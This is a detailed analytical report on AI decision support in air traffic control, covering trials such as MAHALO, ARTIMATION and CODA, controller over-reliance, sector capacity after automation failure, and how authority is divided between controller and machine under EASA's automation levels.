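Controllers in MUFASA accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, which suggests that a system could gain acceptance by imitating the person who uses it. A later SESAR project, MAHALO, built machine-learning models to try this. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the trials in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The trials involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom produced usable data. Each controller received proposals that matched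 their own style, matched the group's average, or came from a model optimised without regard to controllers' preferences.

In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised proposals than with the personal ones, but in one Swedish scenario they agreed much less with the optimised proposals than with either of the other two kinds. Westin and colleagues suggest that the models partly explain these results. Each personal model was based on only six earlier solutions, and most controllers had not solved the repeated conflict in quite the same way every time. The optimised model also aimed to keep aircraft 6 to 8 miles apart in Italy but more than 10 in Sweden.

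The size of the proposed gap seems to have mattered more than whose style the proposal followed. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised model's responded more favourably to its proposals in most comparisons. In an Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, these controllers typically left the proposed gap unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 miles.

MAHALO also shows how a trial's design affects the acceptance rate. Controllers in Sweden had a button to reject a proposal, while those in Italy could adjust it but had no reject button. Turning the chosen aircraft in the opposite direction from the one proposed counts as an adjustment. For aircraft B, the two directions give gaps of 6.7 miles and 1 mile.

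Matching a system's proposals to a controller's own style makes the system easier to work with, but it makes the controller a less independent check. Westin warns in *Strategic Conformance* that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform. A system that imitates a controller may also reproduce that controller's mistakes. If both tend to overestimate how fast a heavy aircraft climbs, the controller will find the proposal familiar and approve it.

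### When an explanation exposes an error

Developers often propose explanations as the remedy. In slides on failures of automation, NASA suggests that transparency could help people respond better to a failure without giving up the benefits of automation, and asks whether this might be a "free lunch". According to *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), EASA separates operational explainability, for end users, from development explainability, for designers and auditors. Only operational explanations can help a controller in the minutes before two aircraft meet.

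Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have found that explanations can increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation therefore has to make the answer easier to check as well as more convincing.

If the system has recorded aircraft A's speed as 400 knots instead of 450, it predicts that turning aircraft B right will leave a gap of 6.6 miles, when the real gap will be about 1 mile. An explanation that displays the predicted gap makes this wrong turn look as safe as the correct left turn, which would leave 6.7 miles. If the display instead shows the speed the system used next to the speed radar measured, the controller can see the mismatch at a glance.

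The MAHALO trial compared three levels of explanation. The basic display showed only the proposed heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also added text that included the gap between aircraft the system was aiming for. Overall, more explanation did not significantly raise acceptance, which was slightly lower in the data. Westin and colleagues reason that the extra detail helped controllers see when the system's intended gap differed from the one they preferred. They conclude that explanations should aim to improve understanding, even if controllers then disagree more. Understanding is a better aim than acceptance, but the trial measured disagreement over preferences, not whether controllers detected errors.

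In the Swedish follow-up to MUFASA, nine trainees said a richer diagram made the reasons for a proposal easier to understand, but the diagram did not change how many proposals they accepted. With proposals based on a colleague's style, the median response time was 13.3 seconds with the richer diagram and 10.2 with the simpler one, although the researchers found no statistically significant difference in response times. If the extra 3 seconds are real, they could matter in a busy sector. On the earlier figures for 180 decisions an hour, lengthening each check from 15 to 18 seconds raises the average wait before a check from 23 to 81 seconds.

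Experienced controllers in another SESAR project, ARTIMATION, objected to this burden. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), showed 21 participants, about half experts and half students, solutions to conflicts in three formats. The plainest format displayed only the solution. A heat map added the safe and unsafe paths that the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard set out the steps in order, with alternatives. Participants studied each display for 30 to 60 seconds before drawing their own solution, whereas a controller in the head-on case described earlier had only 32 seconds to spare in all.

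All the experts said in the debriefing that they preferred the plainest format, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Participants overall also reported understanding the solution better with that format than with the storyboard. Some controllers warned that the heat map could hide other information on the radar display. They thought the richer formats would be more useful in training, where they have time to study how the algorithm works.

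According to *Trusting the Tool*, having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation has also reduced over-reliance. Doing this for every conflict would cancel most of the work a 2B system saves, but controllers could do it for a sample. Proposing a solution for one in 20 of the 180 decisions an hour, at 20 seconds each, would take a controller three minutes of the hour. The provider would also learn how often the controller independently reaches a safe solution. It should not score controllers on whether they match the system's exact turn, because the Swedish study found that controllers often vary the turn themselves.

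### Whether experts calibrate well

Some researchers think that people who are trained to use a tool and know its limits will trust it about as much as it deserves. Kahn and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In 2025 they gave 236 cadets at the US military academy a target identification task, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them revise their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than a comparison group of 702 members of the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. All cadets at the academy receive some training in working with AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this caused the difference.

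The medical studies partly support this view. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. In ARTIMATION, the experts also agreed with the algorithm less often than the students did. Hurter and colleagues observed that experts compared its proposals with their own solutions, which they assumed were better, while students gave the two equal weight. Those who began to doubt themselves when a proposal differed from their own solution were mostly students.

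But people who disagree with the machine more often don't necessarily judge its proposals better. Some ARTIMATION experts rejected solutions because they preferred to share a diversion among several aircraft rather than burden one flight. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't show that they would have spotted an unsafe proposal. The cadets and pathologists also formed their own answers before they saw the machine's, an advantage that a 2B controller may lack.

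Good calibration also depends on what a controller can know about the system's failures. A controller who knows that the system lacks information about a military area can distrust its proposals there and rely on it elsewhere. A false speed for aircraft A comes with no such warning, so the controller can guard against it only by checking the speed, and controllers are less inclined to check a very reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made significantly more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A controller can therefore judge the system's average reliability correctly and still accept the one turn that brings B towards A.

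## Checking that the controller can take the traffic back

A controller who rejects the right turn for aircraft B has to send another instruction, which is ordinary work for one pair of aircraft. But a controller who traces the error to a false speed for aircraft A has reason to doubt the system's other data, and may want to switch the system off and work the whole sector by hand. The system may also stop without warning. In either case, the controller takes over every aircraft the system was handling, and whether one person can do that depends largely on how many there are.

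### How providers set a sector's capacity

Providers limit the traffic in a sector to what its controllers can handle. The FAA's *Models to determine Airspace Capacity* describes several ways to express the limit. An entry count is the number of flights that enter the sector over a period, and an occupancy count is the number inside it at once. Workload models start from the average time a controller needs for each task. In a simple version, the capacity in flights per hour is 3,600*u* / *s*, where *s* is the seconds of controller work each flight requires and *u* is the share of the hour the controller may spend on that work.

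If each flight takes 36 seconds of work and *u* is 60 per cent, the sector can take 60 flights an hour. If each flight spends 18 minutes in the sector, about 18 aircraft are inside at any time. The remaining 40 per cent of the hour is a reserve for uneven traffic and surprises.

Providers differ over how much reserve to keep. In a workshop record from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2025), a participant asks why the FAA considers 90 per cent appropriate when most other models use 60. The reply is that automation takes over coordination and frequency changes, leaving the controller more time for separation.

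Automation can also reduce *s*. Suppose a system that resolves conflicts and sends the instructions halves the controller's work to 18 seconds per flight. At 60 per cent, the formula allows 120 flights an hour, with 36 aircraft in the sector, and the controller is no busier than before. If the system stops, each flight needs 36 seconds again, so 120 flights need 4,320 seconds of work an hour, more than the 3,600 available. This understates the load, because doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict.

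Centres usually relieve an overloaded sector by splitting it. *ATM Sector Management* gives typical triggers, such as expected traffic above 90 per cent of capacity or more than 20 aircraft on the frequency. The controllers of the new sector check their equipment, inform the neighbouring sectors and take over their share of the traffic. Splitting a sector therefore requires spare controllers and a colleague who knows the traffic well enough to hand it over. After a failure at Level 2B or 3A, the centre may have neither. According to de Rooij (2025), automation is expected to address a global shortage of controllers, among other problems.

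Some developers want to both raise capacity and reduce staffing. *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, from the German aerospace research centre DLR, describes a virtual partner that would allow a controller to work alone. In exercises, DLR found that European controllers could safely handle up to 125 per cent of a sector's declared capacity. If the declared capacity was set for two people, a failure of the virtual partner at that level would leave one person with more traffic than two are supposed to handle.

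The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report for the US government, describes this trap by comparing the time controllers need to recover from a failure with the time available. More automation is likely to lengthen the time needed, because controllers know the traffic less well and have had less practice. Denser traffic shortens the time available and leaves fewer safe solutions. Past some point, controllers need more time than they have. The model's curves are hypothetical, so a provider can't use them to find that point.

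### NASA's simulations of very dense traffic

NASA's Ames Research Center has tested automated separation with controllers in traffic far above today's limits. In August 2007, an early study with four retired controllers and five students used traffic at one, two and three times a baseline level (Homola, 2008).

*Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* (Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, 2011) describes a larger simulation that followed in 2010. The simulation covered eight sectors in the central United States, where the normal peak limit was 18 aircraft. One controller per sector worked three hours of simulated traffic on each of four afternoons. The busiest sector peaked at 62 aircraft, although the averages were between 19 and 29.

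The system detected conflicts and, if the delay and change of path stayed within set limits, sent solutions to the aircraft by data link. It also handled all urgent conflicts. Controllers resolved conflicts the system flagged, routed aircraft around storms, kept arrivals on schedule and returned aircraft to their planned paths after urgent manoeuvres.

The simulated traffic would have produced 1,450 losses of separation without any intervention, but only 42 occurred with the system and the controllers at work. That is still about one loss every 2.3 hours in each sector. In 64 per cent of these cases, the system had detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all. In 12 per cent, the controller and the system had issued solutions that clashed.

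The number of aircraft in a sector did not appear to affect the chance of a loss, and controllers' workload depended more on storms and arrival schedules than on that number. After quiet periods, some controllers called the work "dull and boring". These results support the claim that automation can separate much more traffic without overworking controllers, as long as it keeps running.

*Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments* (Mercer, Homola and colleagues) reports an August 2012 simulation that increased traffic and automation together in five sectors.

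| Condition | Aircraft limit per sector | Who resolved conflicts | Mean workload (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | Controller, with a list of predicted conflicts | Nearly 3 |
| Minimum | 22 | Controller, who could also test a new path before issuing it | Nearly 3 |
| Moderate | 27 | Controller, who could also ask the system for a solution | Nearly 3 |
| Maximum | 36 | System, with the controller handling what it flagged | Just below 2 |

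The system detected 2,323 conflicts across all four conditions, and 25 ended in a loss of separation. The Maximum condition had no more losses than the Baseline, despite twice the traffic. The Moderate condition had 60 per cent of the losses. Mercer and colleagues suggest that controllers in that condition may have created further conflicts through their instructions.

The Moderate condition resembles EASA's Level 1B in how it handled conflicts. The system sent routine frequency changes to some aircraft by itself, but only the controller sent solutions to conflicts. Traffic had risen by half because the controller had better tools, but the controller still had to separate every aircraft. A provider can therefore set capacity too high for its controllers even when the automation is working. The Maximum condition had features of both 2B and 3A. The system sent its own solutions, and the controller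 mostly waited for it to flag a problem but could also block its urgent instructions.

The good result in the Maximum condition may partly reflect practice, because the researchers ran the conditions in order of increasing automation and the controllers had the most practice by the time they reached it. The controllers also rated their own situation awareness highest in that condition, but Willems and Truitt had found that controllers could lose awareness without noticing.

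Neither simulation tested what happens when the automation shuts down, but the 2010 results show how it performed when part of it failed. A separate program handled conflicts that the main one had missed or left too late, turning aircraft away from each other without planning their route back. In 24 per cent of the losses of separation, an aircraft that was off its planned path after such a manoeuvre came into a second conflict. Some of these losses were among the most severe.

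Another NASA experiment came closer to a partial takeover. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues mixed aircraft that lacked data link into dense automated traffic and steadily raised their number from about 5 to 20. In a real failure, however, the controller would receive all the aircraft the automation had been handling at once.

### When a sector at twice the manual limit loses its system

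Suppose the sector with a manual limit of 18 aircraft has 36 in it when the system stops. Two aircraft enter and two leave each minute, and each takes 18 minutes to cross. To get back to the limit, 18 aircraft have to leave without being replaced. The controller can't hurry them out, so the time needed depends on how soon the neighbouring sectors stop sending more.

| What the neighbouring sectors do | Time until 18 aircraft remain |
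|---|---|
| Stop all entries at once | 9 minutes |
| Stop all entries after 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Halve the entries at once | 18 minutes |
| Halve the entries after 5 minutes | 23 minutes |

Stopping all entry to the sector for nine minutes keeps out 18 aircraft, which controllers in neighbouring sectors have to turn, slow down or hold. After that, the sector can accept one aircraft a minute instead of two, so another 60 flights an hour have to wait or go elsewhere.

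The controller is overloaded throughout. If the failure also cuts the data link, speaking once to each of the 36 pilots takes nine minutes at 15 seconds an exchange. New conflicts keep arising. In the 2010 simulation, sectors averaging about 24 aircraft would each have had a loss of separation about every four minutes. At that rate, the controller would have three or four conflicts to resolve over 14 minutes, and probably more with 36 aircraft.

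In the 2012 simulation, the system typically began resolving conflicts about eight minutes ahead, so if it stopped, most aircraft would already be on paths that kept them apart for the next few minutes. The exceptions would be aircraft that had just made an urgent turn, because they would stay on the new heading until someone gave them a route back.

The overload takes much longer to clear when a failure affects several sectors. Suppose three such sectors lie in a row, all traffic flows from the first to the third, and no more aircraft enter the first after the failure. Aircraft in the first two sectors keep flying into the third, which stays at 36 aircraft for 36 minutes and falls to 18 only at minute 45. Controllers could hold aircraft in the first two sectors to protect the third, but those two would then stay overloaded for longer.

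The British air traffic service, NATS, had to cut traffic in August 2023, when a flight plan containing two waypoints with the same designator caused a system to shut down. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) reports that staff processed flight plans by hand, which greatly reduced capacity and led to about 2,000 cancelled flights. Cutting traffic is effective when flights are still on the ground, but it can't immediately help a controller who already has 36 aircraft in the air.

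### Keeping the skill to work by hand

Even with traffic back at 18 aircraft, the controller must be able to separate them without the automation. The National Research Council had little doubt that automation eventually erodes most manual skills, because research on many kinds of task shows that people forget what they don't practise. But it said that how much air traffic controllers' skills decline was "not well-known". It also thought some automation could improve control overall. For example, a controller whose display predicts conflicts may get worse at projecting flight paths mentally but better at solving the conflicts.

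IFATCA uses EASA's term "proficiency decay" for the loss of skills and knowledge through lack of recent practice. It is most concerned that controllers will lose the ability to resolve conflicts by hand and make decisions under pressure, which they would need when an AI system fails. It calls simulator training and manual exercises essential, but cites no measurements of how much of either is enough.

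A rough calculation suggests that automation could remove nearly all of a controller's practice at resolving conflicts. At 15 conflicts an hour, close to the rate in NASA's 2010 traffic, a controller who works 1,000 hours a year would face 15,000 conflicts. If the system resolved 99 per cent of them, 150 would remain. Two six-hour days in a simulator at the same rate would add 180, bringing the total to about 2 per cent of the original amount. Nobody has shown whether that is enough for an experienced controller, and trainees who had never worked without the automation would start from a lower level of skill.

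Working live traffic manually maintains controllers' skill and their knowledge of the sector. But if a sector normally handles 36 aircraft, controllers can work it manually only in quiet hours or after the provider has turned flights away. They would then practise with light traffic and still be unprepared for a failure at the peak. A simulator exercise can start with 36 aircraft and a sudden shutdown of the automation, so it is better for training the takeover.

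In the *Review of Automation Policies* (2024), IFATCA's committees proposed training in automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year. They also wanted controllers' proficiency to be a major factor in how much traffic a new system may carry until everyone has enough experience with it. By the same reasoning, a provider could later lower a sector's capacity if its controllers began to do worse in recovery exercises.

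Regulators could make such exercises compulsory through rating requirements. If a controller keeps a rating by working a minimum number of hours, the regulator could count only hours of manual control, or also require the controller to pass a takeover exercise. IFATCA opposes licences that certify a controller only for a particular technical system instead of a geographical area. When a system fails, controllers need to know the local traffic flows and where conflicts tend to occur.

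A provider could test how often controllers need manual practice by giving groups of them takeover exercises one, three and six months after their last practice. If the six-month group took noticeably longer than the others to stabilise the traffic, an annual exercise would be too infrequent.

### Capping capacity or relying on machine fallbacks

In *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), the controllers' federation IFATCA restates its policy that controllers who are responsible for decisions should always be able to manage their area safely if their tools fail. It also calls for a risk assessment of whether controllers can intervene in a disruption, with attention to capacity, complexity and backup systems. Applied strictly, the policy would keep the sector in the example at 18 aircraft, however well the automation performed.

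An older IFATCA policy is weaker because it opposes increases in total workload, rather than traffic, without proof that people and automation together can manage abnormal events. In NASA's 2012 simulation, traffic doubled while the controllers' workload fell, so a provider could argue that the policy did not apply. A limit meant to keep controllers able to take the traffic back has to cover the number of aircraft as well as the controller's workload in normal operation.

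Supporters of higher automation reply that such a cap would lose much of the benefit. Prevot and colleagues identify the controller's workload in separating aircraft as the main limit on en-route capacity, and point out that when demand exceeds capacity, passengers wait on the ground and aircraft fly longer routes. The SESAR Joint Undertaking wants automation in certain phases of flight to manage "both nominal and non-nominal situations". Supporters see little sense in designing the whole operation around a human recovery that would seldom be needed and might not work. A provider can also test a machine fallback in far more simulated failures than any controller could practise.

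Engineers call this approach graceful degradation. Gariel defines it in *Toward a graceful degradation of air traffic management systems* as the process that keeps the airspace safe when something fails or works less well. For example, a system might keep its urgent-conflict program running on separate computers, or stop accepting new aircraft as soon as it detects a fault. Edwards and Lee argue in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations* that designing for graceful degradation requires knowing what can cause the degradation.

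Other designs prepare the controller before the system reaches its limit. In the *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, the system identifies a need for human help, works out whether, when and how to present that need, and carries out the solution after the controller responds. This is meant to avoid sudden, stressful handovers. It can work when the system predicts a storm, but an abrupt shutdown leaves no time to prepare the controller.

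The two positions can partly be reconciled by working out how long the fallback protects the traffic. Let *M* be the manual limit, *T* the time an aircraft takes to cross the sector, *d* the delay before entries stop, and *H* the time for which the existing flight paths keep aircraft apart after a failure. If *H* is at least as long as *d*, and *H* − *d* is shorter than *T*, the highest number of aircraft from which the sector can get back to *M* in time is

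*N* = *M* / (1 − (*H* − *d*) / *T*)

With a manual limit of 18 and a crossing time of 18 minutes, this gives:

| Flight paths stay safe for | Entries stop after | Highest starting number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 18 |
| 8 minutes | 5 minutes | 21 |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 27 |
| 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 36 |

A provider could therefore justify some traffic above the manual limit if it can show that the paths stay safe for that long and that the neighbours can stop entries that fast. NASA's evidence is a reason for caution about the first condition. In 33 of the 42 losses of separation in 2010, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which makes its path harder to predict.

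The calculation also assumes that the system's last instructions were sound. If the controller stopped the system because it was using false speeds, the flight paths it assigned may be unsafe from the start, and *H* may be close to zero. A fallback that uses the same data would not help. Machine fallbacks are therefore more useful when the system stops on its own than when the controller stops it because it is wrong.

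At Level 2B, the controller is supposed to be able to intervene in every action. This is a reason to keep traffic at or near the manual limit, because above it the controller can correct individual instructions but can't safely reject the system as a whole. The automation would still reduce workload and could find better routes, but it would add little capacity. Level 3A is attractive partly because one person can oversee more traffic, so a strict cap would remove much of the reason for installing the system. A provider that exceeds the cap needs a fallback with its own data and software, and should not rely on the controller to recover from a complete failure.

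### Signs that a takeover would fail

A provider that has raised a sector's capacity should be able to produce results from a simulator exercise that began at the new capacity and included a shutdown of the automation. If every takeover exercise began with 18 aircraft, the results don't show what would happen after a failure at 36. The provider should record how long the traffic took to fall to the manual limit and how many losses of separation occurred during that time. It should also report the slowest recoveries, because the National Research Council warned that planning around the median response can lead to very different conclusions from planning around the worst.

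The shutdown should not always be sudden and obvious. The council noted that operators may not notice a gradual failure, and that an intermittent one is hard to diagnose because it may disappear before anyone confirms it. If a controller spends four minutes deciding whether the system has failed, entries stop four minutes later. When flight paths stay safe for eight minutes and neighbours need two minutes to act, that delay lowers the highest starting number from 27 aircraft to 20.

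Records from live operations can show whether controllers feel able to take over. If they switch the automation off when it behaves oddly in light traffic but leave it running when it does the same in heavy traffic, they may have concluded that they could not handle heavy traffic without it.

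## Choosing how to divide decisions between controller and machine

EASA's levels largely leave the provider to choose how to divide the work between controller and machine. The number of decisions a controller has to check, and the number of aircraft the controller may later have to take back, depend on that choice.

### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an instruction and sends it only after the controller agrees. Under management by exception, it sends the instruction unless the controller stops it. The controller has full authority in EASA's sense under consent, but only a veto under exception, as at Level 2B.

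The difference matters most when the controller doesn't respond. Suppose the machine makes 180 decisions an hour, 15 of them to resolve conflicts, and the controller doesn't answer one in ten of them in time. Under consent, 18 instructions an hour stay unsent, and one or two conflicts an hour stay unresolved until someone acts. Under exception, the same 18 instructions go out unchecked. If one instruction in 1,000 is wrong, an unchecked wrong instruction reaches a pilot about every 56 hours.

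On these figures, exception is the safer arrangement for conflicts. But if an instruction only shortens a flight's route, not sending it wastes a little fuel, while sending it unchecked can create a conflict. A provider could therefore require consent for optional instructions and allow exception for those that prevent a loss of separation. This reverses the usual instinct, which is to let the machine handle routine work and require human approval for anything serious.

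The comparison assumes that controllers are equally attentive under both arrangements, but they may not be. Under consent, the machine waits for approval, so when the controller falls behind, unanswered proposals pile up where a supervisor can see them. Under exception, the machine carries on, and nothing on the display shows that the controller has stopped checking. However, a controller who has to approve 180 proposals an hour may start approving them without checking them. The machine then has as much freedom as it would under exception, even though the records show that a human approved every instruction.

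There is little direct evidence on whether automation works better when it waits for the controller's approval or when it acts unless vetoed. In the MUFASA trial the choice made no difference, mainly because controllers nearly always answered within the 15 seconds allowed. Veyrié and colleagues built both arrangements into their digital assistant for routine tasks. In one mode it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In a stronger mode it starts the takeover itself, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. Two experienced controllers who reviewed the design in October 2024 called the 5-second veto period "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still.

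They were judging a veto over tasks such as changing an aircraft's transponder code. A turn that affects separation takes more thought, so the window would have to be longer. The table gives a rough idea of how much longer, assuming that the 180 decisions arrive at random, the controller checks them in order, and each check takes 10 seconds.

| Veto window | Checks finished before the instruction goes out |
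|---|---|
| 5 s | None |
| 10 s | 50% |
| 15 s | 64% |
| 20 s | 82% |
| 30 s | 95% |

Even with a 30-second veto window, nine or ten instructions an hour go out before the controller has finished checking them. The window also delays correct instructions. When aircraft A and B are eight minutes from crossing, a 30-second delay means only a slightly larger turn, but in the head-on case it would use up nearly all of the 32 seconds to spare. A system with a useful veto window therefore has to decide early, when its predictions are less certain.

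The controllers also wanted to be able to take back a task after the window closed, as long as the assistant had not begun it. Veyrié and colleagues adopted this idea and defined a commit point, after which the controller has to correct the action through normal procedures. For a turn, the commit point comes when the pilot receives the message.

### Allocation by flight

A provider can also divide the aircraft instead of the decisions. The controller hands the machine simple flights, such as an airliner crossing the sector in level flight with no other aircraft near its path, and keeps the rest. The controller then has ordinary authority over the flights they keep and a supervisor's authority over those the machine handles.

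The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC), which EUROCONTROL runs for the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, plans a similar division based on the difficulty of the traffic. MUAC's automation strategy aims for fully automated separation in basic situations and automated decision support in complex ones. A reason given in the accompanying notes for taking controllers out of basic situations is that people perform poorly when they have too little to do.

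EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes ARGOS, Maastricht's programme for its next-generation system, as a vision in which the system would detect conflicts and indicate conflict-free options, whereas current tools only detect conflicts. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* showed version 2.19 of a prototype in 2023 and proposed to "leave the routine work to the machine". A prototype is some way from a system that separates live traffic. Before citing Maastricht as a precedent, a safety manager should ask EUROCONTROL how often ARGOS has proposed something unsafe and how quickly controllers noticed.

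The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects that simple tasks can be highly automated without AI. A conventional program that separated the simple flights would fall outside EASA's AI levels, but the controller would find a wrong turn just as hard to notice.

When flights are divided between the controller and the machine, a conflict can still involve one aircraft from each. The table shows the number of possible pairs in a sector of 20 aircraft.

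| Aircraft the machine holds | Pairs held by the machine | Pairs held by the controller | Pairs with one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 105 | 75 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 100 |
| 15 | 105 | 10 | 75 |

If the controller and the machine each handle half the aircraft, more than half of the possible pairs are mixed, with one aircraft under each. Few mixed pairs will be in conflict if the machine receives only flights that are clear of other traffic, but every turn or climb the controller orders can change that. The provider therefore needs a rule for who resolves conflicts in mixed pairs. If the machine's aircraft always gives way, the controller can work more freely, but each instruction may lead the machine to move another aircraft. If the controller resolves every mixed conflict, they have to keep watching the aircraft that were handed to the machine.

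That monitoring reduces the benefit. In the earlier example, each flight took 36 seconds of the controller's work, and the sector could accept 60 flights an hour. Suppose the simple half of the flights take 18 seconds each and the other half 54. Handing the simple half to the machine would remove only a quarter of the work, raising the limit to 80 flights an hour. If the controller spends 5 seconds watching each of the machine's flights, the limit drops to 73. At 18 seconds, the limit is back to 60, because watching a simple flight then takes as long as controlling it.

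A simple flight can also become complicated, for example if a storm blocks its route or its pilot reports a sick passenger and asks to descend. If the machine then hands the flight back, the controller receives an aircraft they have not been following just as it becomes difficult to handle. The machine could return flights as soon as it predicts a complication, but it would then also return many that would have stayed simple.

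IFATCA's objection to leaving humans the hard cases applies here, though less strongly than at Level 3A. The controller loses the easy work but still separates aircraft, and so keeps some practice and some knowledge of the traffic. Among other points about the COVID period, Hendrickx mentions boredom at the working position and high-intensity training to maintain competency. These points support Maastricht's view that a nearly empty sector is bad for controllers, but also suggest that a centre has to replace the practice it takes away.

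### Automation that adapts to workload

Under adaptive automation, the machine takes on more decisions when the controller is busy and hands them back when the workload eases. Veyrié and colleagues designed an assistant to do this as part of CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a SESAR research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026.

The assistant rates three things as low, medium or high: the complexity of the traffic, the load of routine tasks, and the controller's mental state, estimated from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. It rates each for the present and for the near future, and combines the two ratings into a score:

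*S* = *w*₁ × (current rating) + *w*₂ × (predicted rating)

The ratings run from 1 to 3, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The highest of the three scores determines whether the assistant only informs the controller, recommends taking over tasks, or starts taking them over subject to a veto. With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and expected to be high scores 2.5. If recommendations start at 2.3, the assistant offers the controller help before the peak. To keep the mode from switching back and forth rapidly, the score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time, and the thresholds for stepping up and stepping down differ.

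The rules leave some questions about authority for the provider to settle. Because the highest score counts, a poor mental-state score could change the mode by itself, so a tired controller might start losing tasks even in light traffic. Veyrié and colleagues also describe mental state as supporting a change when traffic or tasks are demanding too, and applying the score that way would prevent this problem. If the mental-state estimate becomes unreliable, the assistant switches to a less active mode. This favours the controller's authority, but a loose sensor during a traffic peak would return work to the controller when they are already busy.

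Because the controller remains responsible for separation, the assistant may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart. It also may not take over tasks for any flight in a detected or suspected conflict. Even routine tasks can be unsuitable for the assistant. A controller may be delaying an instruction on purpose to keep options open, or waiting for a pilot's readback. The system has no record of that plan, so the assistant may complete the task early and disrupt it.

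*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports CODA's final trial, held in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. Four controllers recruited through IFATCA worked simulated en-route traffic, with people playing the pilots by voice. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, declined in another and peaked twice in a third. For technical reasons the prototype allocated whole flights instead of tasks, so the trial is also evidence about allocation by flight. A yellow circle marked the flights the AI held. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller approved each transfer. At the higher level, the system assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

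| Measure | Result reported by Bonelli |
|---|---|
| Conflicts | Measurably fewer at traffic peaks |
| Safety in normal conditions | Maintained |
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Flights handled | No measurable change |

Bonelli attributes the workload result partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. Practice would not remove the second cause. The CODA project claims improvements in workload in an announcement that also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation. The final trial, the most realistic of the three activities, does not support that claim.

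The most encouraging result is that there were fewer conflicts at peaks, when controllers most need help. But with only four participants, each counted once, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four would change in the same direction by luck. The project also measured situation awareness by questionnaire, but Willems and Truitt found that controllers can lose awareness without reporting it. The safety result covers only normal conditions, so it doesn't show whether the controllers would have caught an AI error.

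The system's forecasts of the controller's workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but its forecasts of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. Vigilance is the most important of these for an override. A system that forecasts workload well but vigilance badly can determine when to take flights from the controller, but not whether the controller is still watching them.

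A more basic problem for final authority under adaptive automation is that the machine handles most of the traffic when the controller has the least time to supervise it. The reduced workload may still be worth having, but the safety case should use the catch rate measured at peak traffic, not the average over a shift. The controllers who advised Veyrié and colleagues suggested that overload could also trigger an alert to the supervisor, who can open another sector or restrict the traffic.

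### Teaming at Level 2B

EASA expects more of a 2B system than a good division of tasks. The human factors chapter of Issue 02 sets objectives for shared situation awareness, cross-checks between human and machine, and negotiation over solutions. EASA also wants the system to detect poor decisions by the end user when time is critical, so the controller and the machine check each other.

The controllers consulted by Veyrié and colleagues asked for two features that could make errors easier to notice: a symbol beside any value the assistant had changed, and a preview of five or six minutes. They wanted the preview because changes in the division of work affect their plans about that far ahead. On a 2B display, these features would show that the machine, not a colleague, had turned aircraft B, and what it was set to do next. A wrong change is harder to trace if the controller can't tell the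 machine's changes from other information.

Cross-checks are harder to reconcile with the reason for installing the system. Controllers in the workshops said they would not want to lose time checking the assistant, but at Level 2B the controller's authority protects the traffic only if someone does check. If the system is worth having only when nobody needs to verify its work, human verification can't be counted as one of its safeguards.

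Negotiation takes time too. If each exchange takes 15 seconds, a proposal, an objection and a counterproposal take 45 seconds, which is more than the controller has to spare in the head-on case. The concept of operations therefore needs a cut-off after which one party's instruction stands. At Level 2B that has to be the controller's instruction, because the controller, as the end user, can override the system at any time.

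The objective on poor decisions complicates that rule. Suppose again that the system has recorded A's speed as 400 knots instead of 450 and has turned B right. The controller sees the error and orders B to turn left, which was the correct direction from the start. The table compares the real effect of each 5-degree turn with the effect the system calculates, with both turns starting from B's original position and track.

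| Turn for aircraft B | Real gap | Gap the system calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Right, chosen by the system | 1 mile | 6.6 miles |
| Left, chosen by the controller | 6.7 miles | 1.9 miles |

By the system's figures, the controller is replacing a safe turn with one that breaches the separation minimum. A function that looks for poor decisions would flag the correction as the mistake. What follows depends on how much the designer lets the system do about it:

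- If it only warns, the controller keeps the last word but has to spend time reading the warning and deciding to ignore it.
- If it asks for confirmation before sending the instruction, the correction goes out later.
- If it can block or reverse the instruction, the controller no longer has final authority in the situation where it matters most.

The third design would not fit EASA's description of Level 2B. The second might fit, although a 10-second confirmation uses almost a third of the spare time in the head-on case.

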